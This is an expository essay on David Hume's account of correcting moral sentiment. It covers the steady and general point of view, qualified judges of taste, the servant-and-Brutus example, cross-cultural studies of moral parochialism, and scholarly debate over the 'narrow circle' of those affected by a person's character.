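# Hume on correcting moral sentiment: the general point of view, qualified judges, and whether they can specify an artificial moral judge

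## The problem: how a feeling can be mistaken

David Hume (1711–1776) was a Scottish philosopher who held that people tell virtue from vice by feeling, a view philosophers call sentimentalism. Its opponents in his day were the moral rationalists, who thought reason alone could tell them apart. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *David Hume*, the rationalist Samuel Clarke thought it as irrational to deny that killing an innocent person is wrong as to deny that three times three is nine. Hume thought moral judgments come from sentiments, meaning feelings of pleasure or displeasure that arise when someone considers a person, a poem or a building.

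Sentimentalists hold that moral judgment comes from feeling, so they have to explain how a feeling can be mistaken. People feel differently about the same person, yet nobody treats all of their feelings as equally good guides to that person's character. Hume gave one explanation in Book 3 of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) and another in an essay on taste (1757).

Scholars cite both works by paragraph. T 3.3.1.4 is Book 3, Part 3, Section 1, paragraph 4 of the *Treatise*, and ST 7 is paragraph 7 of the essay. EPM stands for *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume's shorter and more readable treatment of ethics.

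### The argument that every sentiment is right

The difficulty is sharpest in Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste*, where he reports the reasoning of philosophers who think a standard of taste is impossible (ST 7). They argue that an opinion refers to something outside itself, so if a thousand people hold different opinions on one subject, only one is true, and the only difficulty is finding out which. A sentiment refers to nothing beyond itself. It marks a relation between the object and the mind of the person feeling it, and without that relation the feeling would not exist. So every one of a thousand different sentiments about an object is right. On this view, beauty exists only in the mind that contemplates it, and looking for a thing's real beauty is as fruitless as asking whether a food is really sweet or bitter when people taste it differently. They conclude that people should be content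 with their own sentiments and leave other people's alone.

Hume does not endorse this argument, but he could hardly dismiss it, because he supplied its main premise. In the *Treatise* section *Of the influencing motives of the will* (T 2.3.3.5), he wrote that a passion has no "representative quality". An angry man's anger no more refers to some other object than his thirst does, or his being over five feet tall. Falsehood is a mismatch between a copy and the thing it copies, so a passion cannot be false, because it copies nothing. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason* (T 3.1.1.9), Hume extended the point to volitions and actions.

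The *Treatise* does leave room for one kind of error. Hume allows that people may loosely call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end (T 2.3.3.6). Strictly, the fault even then lies in the belief. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing for it once he learns that it isn't. Similarly, someone who condemns a neighbour for a theft the neighbour did not commit has a fact wrong, and the blame ought to fade once the fact is corrected. "Concerning Moral Sentiment", the first appendix to the 1751 *Enquiry*, accordingly gives reason a considerable share in praise and blame, since only reason can show what a quality or an action tends to bring about (EPM App1.2).

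False beliefs account for much ordinary moral disagreement, but not all of it. Two people may know the same facts about a politician and still feel differently about him. Hume holds that the understanding cannot condemn a feeling that rests on no false belief (T 2.3.3.6). His extreme example is that it is "not contrary to reason" to prefer the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger.

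The argument at ST 7 is weak where it moves from the claim that no sentiment is false to the claim that every sentiment is right. The first claim does not imply the second. A blunt knife is neither true nor false, but it is a worse knife than a sharp one. If sentiments cannot be ranked by truth, they might still be ranked by something else.

Hume's own reply, at ST 8, instead points to what people do. Common sense supports the saying that there is no disputing about tastes, but it also supports the opposite view. John Ogilby was a seventeenth-century translator of Homer and Virgil whom later poets mocked. Anyone who ranked him equal to Milton would seem as extravagant as someone who thought a mole-hill as high as Teneriffe. Some readers may really prefer Ogilby, but, as Hume puts it, "no one pays attention to such a taste". People accept the natural equality of tastes when two works are nearly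 equal, but forget it when one is far better than the other.

A defender of the proverb can answer that contempt for Ogilby's admirers is just one more sentiment, and a popular one. Hume also thought it equally absurd to rank John Bunyan with the essayist Joseph Addison, but many later readers have put Bunyan higher, so polite opinion in 1757 could evidently be confident and wrong. This second objection doesn't support the proverb, however, since anyone who makes it is calling the sentiment of Hume's contemporaries mistaken. The examples show that people cannot easily do without a distinction between better and worse taste, but not what the distinction consists in. At ST 6 Hume says he is looking for a rule that would reconcile different sentiments or, failing that, a decision "confirming one sentiment, and condemning another".

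The same problem arises in ethics. Writers of all nations praise justice and prudence, but Hume observes at ST 3 that some of this agreement comes from language, because the word "virtue" already implies praise. The differences appear in particular cases. Homer and the French writer Fénelon both commend prudence and heroism, but they admire different men. Homer's Ulysses lies for the pleasure of it, while Ulysses' son, as Fénelon portrays him, would sooner risk his life than depart from the truth.

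### What a moral sentiment is

To see how a moral sentiment could go wrong, we need to know how Hume thought it arose. In his best-known statement on this (T 3.1.1.26), he says that if you examine a wilful murder from every side, you will find passions, motives, volitions and thoughts, but you will not find the vice until you look within yourself and discover a sentiment of disapproval. He compares vice and virtue to colours and sounds, which the philosophers of his time took to be perceptions in the mind.

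Taken literally, the passage makes moral error almost impossible. If "murder is vicious" means only that I have a feeling of blame when I contemplate murder, then I am wrong only when I misreport my feelings. Whether Hume meant this is in dispute. There are four main readings, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Hume's Moral Philosophy*:

- A moral judgment is a feeling, or gives vent to one, and states no fact.
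- It describes what a spectator feels, or would feel from a shared point of view.
- It credits the person judged with a trait that tends to cause such feelings in a suitable spectator.
- Moral feelings and moral beliefs are separate states, and only the beliefs can be true or false.

Several of these readings allow that a feeling can be mistaken, but they do so by introducing a spectator who meets certain conditions. Whether a feeling is mistaken then depends mostly on those conditions.

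Hume's definition of moral feeling already includes some conditions, because not every pleasure that a person gives us is a moral one. Wine and music both please us, but in different ways, so nobody calls wine harmonious. The moral pleasure is approbation, the pleasant feeling of approval that a spectator has on considering someone's character, and disapprobation is its painful opposite. Hume says that this feeling arises only when we consider a character "in general", apart from our own interest (*Moral distinctions deriv'd from a moral sense*, T 3.1.2.4). A student whose professor gives her an undeserved top mark will be pleased, but if she is honest she will not call her pleasure moral approval (the example is from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). The two kinds of feeling are easy to confuse. We seldom separate an enemy's opposition to us from real villainy, just as we find it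 hard to hear that an enemy has a musical voice, though a person with a fine ear and some self-command can separate the two feelings.

The spectator judges a person's character. At T 3.3.1.4–5, in the section *Of the origin of the natural virtues and vices*, Hume argues that an action is virtuous or vicious only as a sign of some lasting quality in the person who did it. An act that springs from no constant principle in the agent has no influence on love or hatred, and so has no place in morals. Actions are better evidence of character than words or wishes, but they are still only evidence. If a miser gives generously once, on a whim, the spectator learns little about his character from the gift.

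Sympathy links a person's character to the spectator's approbation of it. Hume uses the word for the process by which an idea of another person's feeling becomes a feeling of one's own, rather than for pity, and he describes its stages in *Of the love of fame* (T 2.1.11.3–8). The spectator first notices outward signs, such as a face or a tone of voice, and infers from them what the other person feels. At this point he has only an idea of a feeling, which he attributes to the other person. In Hume's psychology, ideas and feelings differ only in how forcefully they strike the mind. Everyone also has a constant and very lively awareness of himself, and some of that liveliness passes to whatever he connects with himself. The spectator connects other people with himself because they resemble him, and some are also near him or related to him, so his idea of their feeling gains strength until it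 becomes the feeling.

Sympathy can begin with the causes of a feeling as well as its signs. At T 3.3.1.7 Hume imagines being present before an operation, watching the assistants lay out the bandages and heat the irons. The preparations fill him with pity and terror before the surgeon has touched the patient. In the same paragraph he compares human minds to strings wound to the same pitch, so that the motion of one passes to the rest.

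Hume uses the case of justice to argue that approbation comes from sympathy (T 3.3.1.9–10). He thought people invented the rules of justice for the good of society. We approve of these rules even in distant countries and past ages, where we have nothing to gain. We must therefore be pleased by the good they do for strangers, which can please us only through sympathy. Since sympathy is enough to produce approbation in this case, Hume extends the explanation to generosity, clemency, moderation and most other virtues. He does so on the principle that we should not multiply causes without need, so the extension is an inference to the simplest explanation, not a proof. But sympathy depends on relations to oneself, so it is stronger for a friend than for a stranger, and a moral sentiment that came straight from it would have the same bias.

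The correction of feeling looks like the work of reason unless we distinguish calm feelings from violent ones. Hume divides passions and similar feelings into these two kinds in *Of Pride and Humility* (T 2.1.1.3). The sense of beauty and deformity, in actions as well as in objects, is calm, while love, hatred, grief and joy are violent. He warns that the division is "far from being exact", because music can produce raptures and love can fade until one barely notices it. A calm passion moves a person with little felt agitation. Reasoning also causes little agitation, so people confuse the two (T 2.3.3.8). When a man masters his anger and gives an enemy his due, he will probably say that reason has won. Hume thinks a calm passion has prevailed over a violent one, and he calls the general habit of this "strength of mind". Reason can inform a feeling, but only another feeling can resist it,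 and both of Hume's methods of correction have to work within that limit.

### Two methods of correction

The *Treatise* of 1740 deals with errors that come from the spectator's position. He is closer to some people than to others, and he has interests of his own. Hume's remedy is to judge from a "steady and general" point of view (T 3.3.1.15), which spectators in different situations can share. He compares this to seeing a beautiful face at twenty paces. It gives less pleasure than it would close by, but we do not call it less beautiful, because we know how it would look from nearer. The observer sees well but is standing too far away, and he can allow for that.

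"Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) deals with the spectator's faculties. A man with a fever would not insist that his palate could settle a question about flavours (ST 12), and changing his position would not help. Hume grants that beauty is not a quality in the object, but he adds at ST 16 that objects have qualities "fitted by nature" to produce particular feelings. This is his answer to the argument at ST 7. A reader who feels nothing when such a quality is present has missed something, even though his lack of feeling misrepresents nothing. At ST 23 Hume says that one may pronounce a sentiment "erroneous". The standard is the joint verdict of qualified judges, people with delicacy, practice, comparison, good sense and freedom from prejudice.

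The two methods require different things. Anyone can, with some effort, correct for his own position, but by Hume's own estimate few people are qualified judges, and the rest must recognise such judges and learn from them. The methods overlap somewhat, since a critic free from prejudice has to forget that he is the author's friend or enemy, which is a change of position. Still, a spectator could set aside all his interests and remain too dull to notice that a generous man humiliates the people he helps. Hume's remark about colour at ST 12 leaves room for both kinds of correction, since he takes a thing's true colour to be the one it has in daylight, to a healthy eye.

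Many later philosophers came to share Hume's starting point, so they face the same question. Expressivists hold that a moral sentence expresses an attitude and does not describe a fact. Peter Geach objected in 1965 that this cannot account for sentences such as "if it is good to be kind to your mother, it is good to be kind to your father", because the "if" clause does not express approval. Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism starts from attitudes and tries to justify talk of moral truth and knowledge. In an interview, Blackburn and Dall'Agnol's *Quasi-Realism in Moral Philosophy* (2002), he claims to know that one should not be unkind to children, because he cannot envisage a good position from which he would give the conviction up. He only believes that there should be a minimum wage, because an economist might talk him out of it. To call an attitude mistaken, on this approach, is roughly to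 say that a better outlook would not include it. "Better" has to mean better as judged by other attitudes, since the expressivist's explanation does not start from moral facts. Hume offers two accounts of the better attitude. It belongs either to someone who has set aside his own position or to someone with finer faculties. Blackburn would probably be wary of the second account, since Hume's qualified judges invite a complaint he makes in the same interview. He calls it elitist to hold, as he thinks John McDowell and some of his followers do, that people with the right training respond correctly and everyone else's responses can be discounted.

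## Leaving one's own position: the steady and general point of view

Hume raises an objection to his own account of approbation at T 3.3.1.14. People sympathise more with those near them than with those far away, more with acquaintances than with strangers, and more with their countrymen than with foreigners. If approbation comes from sympathy, it should vary in the same way. Yet people give the same approbation to the same qualities "in China as in England". The objector concludes that esteem must come from somewhere else, since it stays the same when sympathy varies. Chamberlain, in *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the “Common Point of View”*, credits the Hume scholar Rachel Cohon with naming this the "variability objection".

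On Hume's theory, sympathy works through likeness and nearness to oneself, so he cannot defend it as even-handed. He first replies that the problem is not peculiar to his theory, because feelings vary with distance whatever causes them (T 3.3.1.15). Nobody gets as lively a pleasure from the virtues of a man who lived in Greece two thousand years ago as from those of a close friend, yet nobody claims to esteem the friend more. The reply works against Francis Hutcheson, who traced approval to a special moral sense and would have to explain the same variation. It has less force against a rationalist, who thinks that reason perceives virtue and so expects the verdict to be the same at any distance. Hume believes he has already refuted the rationalists, but he still has to show how varying feelings can lead to constant verdicts, a task he calls "the easiest matter in the world".

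### A position that other speakers can share

If praise simply followed feeling, a man's honesty would seem to grow when he moved in next door and shrink when he moved away, though he had not changed. Hume says our situation is "in continual fluctuation", and a distant stranger may soon become a familiar acquaintance. People also stand in different positions at the same time. If each described a man only as he appeared from "his peculiar point of view", they would constantly contradict one another, and Hume thinks they could not converse "on any reasonable terms". To avoid this, people fix on "some steady and general points of view" and place themselves there in thought, wherever they really are.

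*Of The Standard of Sentiments* (Goodine 2012) distinguishes a steady point of view from a general one. A point of view is steady if the same judge can return to it at different times, and general if other people can take it up too. It can be either without being the other. A man who always judged people by their usefulness to his own family would have a steady point of view, but his neighbours could not share his verdicts. People caught up in a wartime panic may agree completely for a week and be ashamed of themselves a month later.

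Hume writes "points" in the plural, probably because the position changes with the person being judged. The spectator always imagines himself close to that person and the people who deal with him, so he takes a different position to judge a Chinese magistrate than to judge an English one.

Hume models the general point of view on how we correct what we see. Gardelin, in *Hume's General Point of View and Its Role in Moral Judgments*, quotes the philosopher Christine Korsgaard's list of Hume's reasons for adopting a general viewpoint, which includes avoiding contradictions, making conversation possible and stabilising all judgments of the senses. When we see a beautiful face from twenty paces, we know what effect it would have from nearby, "and by that reflection we correct its momentary appearance" (T 3.3.1.15).

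The observer does not need to walk up to the face, or even to have seen it up close before. Goodine, for example, has only ever seen the pitcher's mound at his local baseball stadium from the side, but he judges that it is round because he can imagine how it would look from above. If morals work the same way, a spectator can judge an ancient Greek he can never meet.

Moral judgment is more like judging beauty than judging shape. We can check that the mound is round by measuring it, but we can't measure a face's beauty apart from the pleasure it gives. Sayre-McCord (2014), in *Hume and Smith on Sympathy, Approbation, and Moral Judgment*, thinks Hume's moral standard is like this. On this reading, a trait is a virtue if it would win approval from the favoured position, and we have no independent way to identify it as one. Hume therefore needs a separate reason for favouring that position, and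 conversation supplies one.

People often converse from their own positions without confusion. Two diners can tell each other that they like different dishes, and a speaker who calls someone "my rival" confuses nobody, since "my" shows that he is speaking from his own position. Problems arise when speakers use a word like "vicious", which has no such marker, to express feelings that only they have. So Hume has a good argument that a common vocabulary of praise and blame needs a common position. That vocabulary is useful to anyone who wants to warn a stranger about a bad man.

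The argument does not settle which common position to choose. If people agreed to rank everyone by obedience to the king, their verdicts would also be steady and easy to share. Hume answers that once people have been "loosen'd" from their first station, no other position is as convenient as sympathy with those who deal with the person they are judging (T 3.3.1.18). They are already in the habit of taking up this position. For example, a man is mortified to hear that his breath stinks, although it doesn't bother him, because he enters into the feelings of the people who have to smell it (T 3.3.1.26).

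### The servant and Marcus Brutus

Hume compares a diligent and faithful servant with Marcus Brutus, the Roman senator who helped to kill Julius Caesar (T 3.3.1.16). We may feel stronger love and kindness toward our own servant than toward Brutus, but we do not therefore call the servant's character more laudable. We know that if we were as close to Brutus, we would feel much more affection and admiration for him.

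Suppose, using invented numbers (Hume gives none), that a character's merit is the strength of the response it would excite in a spectator close by, and that this is 4 for the servant and 9 for Brutus. The felt response is the merit multiplied by a nearness weight, which is 1 for someone close and 0.2 for someone remote. The employer then feels 4 × 1 = 4 for the servant and 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 for Brutus, so the servant comes first. If the employer instead gives both men the same positive weight, Brutus comes first. At a weight of 0.2, for example, the figures are 0.8 for the servant and 1.8 for Brutus.

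A historian who has studied Brutus's letters for thirty years and knows the servant only by report would feel more strongly about Brutus than about the servant.

| Spectator | Servant (merit 4) | Brutus (merit 9) | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer, by feeling alone | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 × 0.2 = 1.8 | Servant |
| Historian, by feeling alone | 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Brutus |
| Employer, after the correction | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Brutus |
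| Historian, after the correction | 4 × 1 = 4 | 9 × 1 = 9 | Brutus |

Before the correction, the two contradict each other about which man has the better character. Afterwards they agree, provided that they believe the same things about both men and have similar sensibilities. The historian's ranking was right from the start, but only by luck, because she would still have preferred Brutus, by 3 to 0.8, if his merit had been 3.

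The employer has to infer Brutus's merit from his faint feeling (1.8) and an estimate of the fraction of its strength that remains at this distance (0.2), which gives 1.8 ÷ 0.2 = 9. If he thought distance had only halved his response, he would get 3.6 and still rank the servant first. The correction therefore depends on a factual belief about one's own feelings, and Hume says that we learn the method from experience. He leaves open whether the correction changes the feeling itself or only the words we use.

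Simple multiplication also leaves something out, because distance can reverse a feeling as well as weaken it. Sayre-McCord describes Hume's principle of comparison, by which another person's pleasure can pain us when we compare it with our own, and his pain can please us. Someone safe on shore may enjoy his safety more when he sees a distant ship struggling in a storm, but if the ship comes close enough for him to see the horror on people's faces, he feels only compassion. No positive weight could represent his first reaction. From the shared position he would disregard his own safety, so he would have nothing to compare with their danger.

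Chamberlain doubts that moral sentiments need this kind of correction. He argues that when we think of a trait simply as a case of benevolence, we automatically feel the same calm approbation wherever its owner lives. Our love or gratitude does vary, but people leave these out when they assess a character in public. The servant passage gives him some support, since the feelings Hume mentions there are "love and kindness" and "affection and admiration". But at T 3.3.1.21 Hume writes of correcting "the different sentiments of virtue" that come from distance. Chamberlain grants that such passages count against his view, and relies mainly on the later *Enquiry*.

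### The spectator's own interest

For Hume, a spectator has to set aside his own interest as well as distance. In our general judgments, he says, we do not blame a man for opposing us when his own interest is at stake, because we allow for a degree of selfishness in everyone (T 3.3.1.17). A shopkeeper may be furious with a competitor who undercuts him, but if he would think no worse of a stranger who did the same to somebody else, he has no ground for calling the competitor wicked.

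At T 3.3.1.30 Hume explains why the spectator's interest drops out altogether. Everyone's pleasures and interests are different, so people who judged by their own could never agree. The only ones that look the same to every spectator are those of the person under judgment and of the people connected with him. This fits Hume's list of the four sources of approval. A trait pleases a spectator when it is naturally fitted to be:

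- useful to other people, like generosity;
- useful to the person who has it, like prudence or industry;
- agreeable to other people, like wit;
- agreeable to the person who has it, like cheerfulness.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats these as empirical generalisations, not definitions of virtue. Spectators first pick out the virtues by feeling approbation, and Hume then finds that the traits they approve of are all useful or agreeable to someone.

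The second source is especially good evidence for sympathy. Hume describes a man whose main merit is his skill in business, which has got him out of great difficulties (T 3.3.1.25). Hume esteems him at once, though the man is a stranger and the skill mostly benefits its owner. Neither self-interest nor concern for the public explains this, so Hume concludes that he must be sharing in the stranger's good fortune. He admits that such shared pleasures are fainter than our own, but thinks they can counterbalance our own even in practice because they are "more constant and universal".

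### Do people blame distant wrongs equally?

Similarly, Hume says that we blame a bad action we read of in history as much as one "perform'd in our neighbourhood t'other day" (T 3.3.1.18). Psychologists have come close to testing this claim.

Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015), in *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, interviewed 237 adults. Five of the societies were small-scale, in South America, Fiji, Indonesia and Melanesia. The other two samples came from a Ukrainian village and from two cities in California. Participants heard seven short stories of clear wrongdoing, including a theft from a stranger, a rape, and a man beating his wife without provocation. They rated each act on a five-point scale from "extremely bad" to "extremely good". They then rated it again, supposing in turn that a local authority had called it "not bad", that it had happened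 long ago, and that it had happened far away in another society.

In all seven societies, participants judged acts less severely if they had happened long ago or far away. The Ukrainian villagers softened their judgments a great deal, the Californians less, and the Fijian villagers much less. Fessler and colleagues had predicted this softening on evolutionary grounds, since condemning a wrongdoer benefits the condemner mostly when the wrongdoer is local. Some psychologists had predicted the opposite, on the theory that people think about distant events more abstractly and so more in terms of moral principle.

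Piazza and Sousa (2016), in *When injustice is at stake, moral judgements are not parochial*, reanalysed the same data and drew a different conclusion. When the act was long ago or far away, between 77% and 98% of responses in each society were still on the bad side of the scale, and between 56% and 82% did not soften at all. They also doubt that a move from "extremely bad" to "bad" means much.

Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues (2016) replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* that they had expected people only to condemn distant wrongs less, not to excuse them. On average, participants who softened their judgments outnumbered those who hardened them by more than nine to one when the wrong was long ago and by more than eleven to one when it was far away. The effect held in six of the seven societies even when the researchers reduced the scale to "bad" and "not bad".

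Piazza and Sousa report a smaller imbalance. Among responses that rated both the near and the distant wrong as bad, 16% were milder about the distant one and 10% were harsher, with the authority question included. About a tenth of all responses rated only the near wrong as bad, and counting these as milder too makes the figures roughly 24% and 9%. On either count, most people blamed near and distant wrongs equally, and those who did not were more likely to go easier on the distant ones.

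Holbrook, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Moral parochialism and causal appraisal of transgressive harm*, measured the difference on a finer scale. They put six of the stories to 52 people in Seoul and 69 in Los Angeles, using a nine-point scale on which 1 was extremely bad and 5 was neutral. In Los Angeles the average rating rose from 1.98 to 2.23 for acts far away and 2.31 for acts long ago. In Seoul it rose from 2.01 to 2.61 and 2.64. If we measure the strength of condemnation by the gap between a rating and the neutral point, 79% to 92% of it remained when the act was distant in place or time. A discount of that size would not put the servant ahead of Brutus, who would still lead by 7.2 to 4 with a weight of 0.8. It would matter in close cases, since a remote character of merit 4.5 would score 3.6 and fall behind the servant.

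Taken literally, then, Hume's claim that we blame equally is false of a sizeable minority. He does concede that the corrections are "not altogether efficacious", but his examples are failures of love and forgiveness. He thinks the corrections do govern what we say when we "pronounce in general" about virtue and vice (T 3.3.1.21). The people in these experiments were making such pronouncements, and some of them still blamed distant wrongs less.

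This shows that the correction is less extensive than Hume supposed, but it is weaker evidence against his account of the practice. On Sayre-McCord's reading, Hume derives the standard from the overall pattern of our judgments, including our judgments of other people's judgments. Individual verdicts can still vary with distance, and when they do, they are mistaken by our own standard. To refute Hume on this reading, one would have to find people who judged a distant theft less harshly and, on reflection, stood by the difference. Participants rated the near and distant versions in the same interview, so they had some chance to notice the difference, but nobody asked them to defend it. Fessler and colleagues also cannot rule out that some participants were reporting how the act would have seemed to people living at that time or place, although they think this unlikely.

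The results even help Hume a little with the variability objection, which assumes that esteem does not vary with distance. If verdicts do vary somewhat, they look more like the product of an imperfectly corrected sympathy than of a faculty unaffected by distance. Hume's theory also implies that feelings decline more steeply with distance than verdicts do, but none of these experiments measured both.

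None of them measured praise either, though Hume's examples of the Chinese virtues and Brutus both involve praise. Holbrook and colleagues point out that people may have less to gain from praising distant strangers than from condemning them, because praising outsiders can look like a lack of commitment to one's own group. If so, people may discount distant virtue more heavily than distant crime, and Hume's claim about China and England would be harder to defend than his claim about crimes in history.

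## The narrow circle: whose pleasure and pain counts

Hume asks a spectator to set aside his own position and imagine himself beside the person he is judging and the people who deal with that person. In Hume Texts Online's *Of the other virtues and vices*, an original-spelling text of Part 3 of Book 3, Hume describes these people as "those who have an intercourse with any person" (T 3.3.1.17), "those, who have any commerce with the person we consider" (T 3.3.1.18) and "persons, who have a connexion with him" (T 3.3.1.30). In Hume's day "intercourse" and "commerce" could mean dealings of any kind. The best-known phrase, "that narrow circle, in which any person moves", comes at T 3.3.3.2.

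Suppose a spectator wants to judge a village doctor in another country. He considers how her patience or carelessness usually affects her patients, her colleagues, her family and herself, and by sympathising with them he approves of her or blames her. Hume limits the spectator's sympathy to these people partly because he wants a position that all spectators can share, and partly because of what we can expect of the doctor.

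### Limited generosity

At T 3.3.3.2, Hume says experience teaches us that people's generosity seldom extends beyond their friends and family or, at most, their native country. Knowing this, "we expect not any impossibilities" from anyone. We look only at the circle a person moves in, and if his passions naturally make him useful there, we approve of him. Hume makes a similar allowance for a rival's selfishness.

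At T 3.2.2.8 Hume observes that we blame a man who centres all his affections on his family, and also a man who cares so little for them that he puts a stranger first. People therefore judge a person's partiality against the usual amount, and blame him for straying too far from it in either direction.

Hume does not make clear whether the usual amount of benevolence could change. *Hume and the Limits of Benevolence* (Vitz 2002) sets out two explanations of why benevolence is limited, and commentators disagree about which is right. One is that people cannot feel benevolence towards those with whom they have no connection. The other is that they could feel it towards anyone, but seldom meet people other than family, friends and fellow citizens. On the second explanation, a person who regularly dealt with foreigners might reasonably be expected to show more benevolence than a farmer who never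 left his parish.

Sympathy reaches further than generosity. Hume says a house may displease me because it is inconvenient for its owner, and yet I may refuse to give a shilling towards rebuilding it (T 3.3.1.23). A feeling must "touch the heart" to control our passions, but it can influence our taste without going beyond the imagination. A spectator can therefore blame a man for harming people even if neither of them would give up anything to help those people.

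### The ultimate test

Hume gives "the ultimate test of merit and virtue" at T 3.3.3.9. A person's character is perfect, as far as other people are concerned, if I could wish to stand to him in every relation of life. It is entirely perfect if he also treats himself as well as he treats others. Hume's examples are a safe companion, an easy friend, a gentle master, an agreeable husband and an indulgent father.

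The test is strict, because the pleasure a man gives his friends does not make up for the torment he causes his servant. Hume says that when a quality makes someone "incommodious" to the people who live and converse with him, we call it a fault "without any farther examination". The test also depends on what I could wish, not on what the people around him report, so a master can still fail it when his servant is too cowed to resent him.

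### An official who robs distant taxpayers

Suppose an official who looks after a province's tax money steals from it, spends part of the money on his family and uses the rest to do favours for clients and colleagues. His family, clients and colleagues all love him. The taxpayers live far away, have never met him, and lose too little each to notice. To use invented numbers, he and his family are five people who gain 8 units of happiness each, thirty clients and colleagues gain 2 each, and 10,000 taxpayers lose 0.05 each.

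| Whose pleasure and pain counts | Total | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| He and his family | 5 × 8 = 40 | Approval |
| Everyone he deals with in person | 40 + 30 × 2 = 100 | Approval |
| Everyone his conduct affects | 100 − 10,000 × 0.05 = −400 | Blame |

Hume does not add up pleasures like this, and his spectator judges a lasting trait, not one year's thefts. But the official's trait is a readiness to take from people he will never meet to please people he does meet, and that trait will usually have this pattern of effects.

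Nothing in Hume's text supports drawing the circle around the family. Clients have dealings with the official too, and the ultimate test considers him "with all his relations in society". The choice between the other two circles is harder. At T 3.3.3.2 Hume says that our sentiments agree with other people's only when we consider the advantage or harm of those with "any immediate connexion or intercourse" with the person. A taxpayer who has never met the official hardly seems to have an immediate connexion with him. However, Ben-Moshe argues in *Hume's General Point of View* that a person has several circles and that one of a ruler's circles includes the country's citizens. If an office connects a man with everyone it serves, the taxpayers belong in the second row of the table as well as the third. The official then fails the ultimate test, since nobody could wish to be one of those taxpayers.

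Hume thinks that distant victims can affect our judgment. Most people admire military heroes, he says, but "men of cool reflection" are less enthusiastic, because they think of the ruined provinces and sacked cities (T 3.3.2.15). Yet he adds that when we turn from these evils to the hero himself, his dazzling character overpowers our pain at what he has done. This passage explains why people admire conquerors but doesn't settle whether they should. At T 3.3.3.3 he says more bluntly that courage and ambition without benevolence are fit only to make "a tyrant and public robber".

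Hume can also condemn the official without enlarging the circle, because stealing is unjust. Earlier in Book 3, in the section that Libertarianism.org reprints as *Justice and Property*, he argues that people needed rules of justice only because their generosity is "confin'd" and nature's provision for them is scanty. The rules protect people whom nobody's affection would protect. Taylor (2015), in *Justice, Sympathy and the Command of our Esteem*, concludes that in the *Treatise* sympathy extends our approval and blame to everyone within the scope of the rules. The rules cover taxpayers whether or not they meet the official.

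Annette Baier's *How Wide Is Hume's Circle?* (2006) develops this into a general reading. She points out that the phrase "narrow circle" occurs in a section called *Of goodness and benevolence*, and argues that we need the narrow circle only to judge those virtues. To judge others, such as justice, we need a more extensive sympathy. On her reading the official is kind and unjust, and his family are right about his kindness. Hume's statements at T 3.3.1.17–18 and 3.3.1.30 are harder to fit with this reading, because they are about character in general and still refer to people who have dealings with the person. But their wording is loose enough to allow wider circles for some virtues than for others, and no single narrow circle can account for Hume's views about justice.

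Justice does not help when the harm is lawful. *Stability and Partiality in Hume's Moral Philosophy* (Kelly 2004) describes wealthy communities that use zoning rules to keep out high-density housing. The residents want to protect their families and neighbours and do not consider the effect on people with low incomes, who end up with worse schools. Suppose that an official drafts such a rule, breaks no law and is a good neighbour to everyone he knows. Our verdict on him may depend entirely on how wide a circle of people we consider.

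### Objections to judging through the circle

According to Ben-Moshe, Baier and Rachel Cohon have objected that a person may show different traits to different people. A shopkeeper may be patient with customers and brutal at home, so a spectator who sympathises only with the customers will think well of him. The ultimate test answers this objection in principle because it also includes his wife and children, but in practice a spectator may know nothing about them.

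Cohon also objects that one trait can affect members of the circle differently. A manager's bluntness may help a confident employee and crush a timid one. Hume tells us to sympathise with both, and the ultimate test implies that bluntness is a fault if I could not wish to be the timid employee. But nearly every trait is unwelcome to somebody, so by this test nearly every trait is a fault, and we cannot use it to judge which of two imperfect managers is better. To solve this, Ben-Moshe proposes that spectators who have sympathised with different circles pool what they know.

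The members of the circle may themselves be biased, an objection that Ben-Moshe finds in Jacqueline Taylor's *Hume on the Standard of Virtue* (2002). Most of a planter's friends, for example, might enjoy hearing how harshly he treats his slaves, and a spectator who sympathises with them would share some of their pleasure. The slaves also have dealings with him, so on Hume's text they belong to the circle and their pain counts. But his friends' pleasure still counts in his favour, and Hume gives no reason to exclude it.

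Loeb (2004), in *Stability and Justification in Hume's Treatise, Another Look*, thinks that Hume can correct for some of this bias. The shared position is meant to make our judgments stable, and a judgment based on ignorance is likely to change when someone learns more. Spectators should therefore use whatever information is readily available, even if most members of the circle lack it. Loeb admits that some biases, such as an aversion to people with a disfigurement, do not depend on misinformation. For these he suggests that the spectator think of people only as family, friends, acquaintances, countrymen or foreigners, and so ignore the details that trigger prejudice. Loeb also allows that members of a circle might be oversensitive, or might be psychopaths with little capacity for empathy, and he adds that the spectator should perhaps have a "normal" degree of sensitivity. Hume probably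 needs this standard, but it does not come from the circle.

Stephen Darwall objects that the circle fails to remove the variation it was meant to remove. The official's cousin will sympathise more strongly with the official's family than a foreign journalist will, so their verdicts will still differ. Loeb agrees that this would follow if each spectator sympathised with the circle from his own position, but he thinks the spectator sympathises as though he were a member of the circle. This fits Hume's remark that we place ourselves in the general points of view "in our thoughts". A smaller difficulty remains, because the members of a circle are not equally close to one another. The official's wife and his office rival are both insiders, but they would not sympathise with the same people to the same degree.

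### People outside the circle

On Loeb's reading, the spectator considers everyone whom a trait typically affects, including strangers and foreigners, but he feels most for members of the circle and less for people further away. Loeb calls the result "weighted" and "universalist". In the official's case, suppose that the family and clients have a weight of 1 and the taxpayers a weight of *w*. The total is then 100 − 500*w*, so the spectator approves of the official if *w* is below 0.2 and blames him if it is above. Loeb does not say how large the weights should be, so his reading counts the taxpayers but does not settle whether the spectator blames the official.

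As an interpretation of Hume, Loeb's view has to account for T 3.3.3.2, where the harm Hume mentions is to people with an immediate connexion. Loeb grants that Hume often writes as if only effects on the circle mattered. He rejects that reading because it leaves sympathy as variable as before. That is a good reason to improve Hume's theory, but a weaker reason to think Hume held the improved version.

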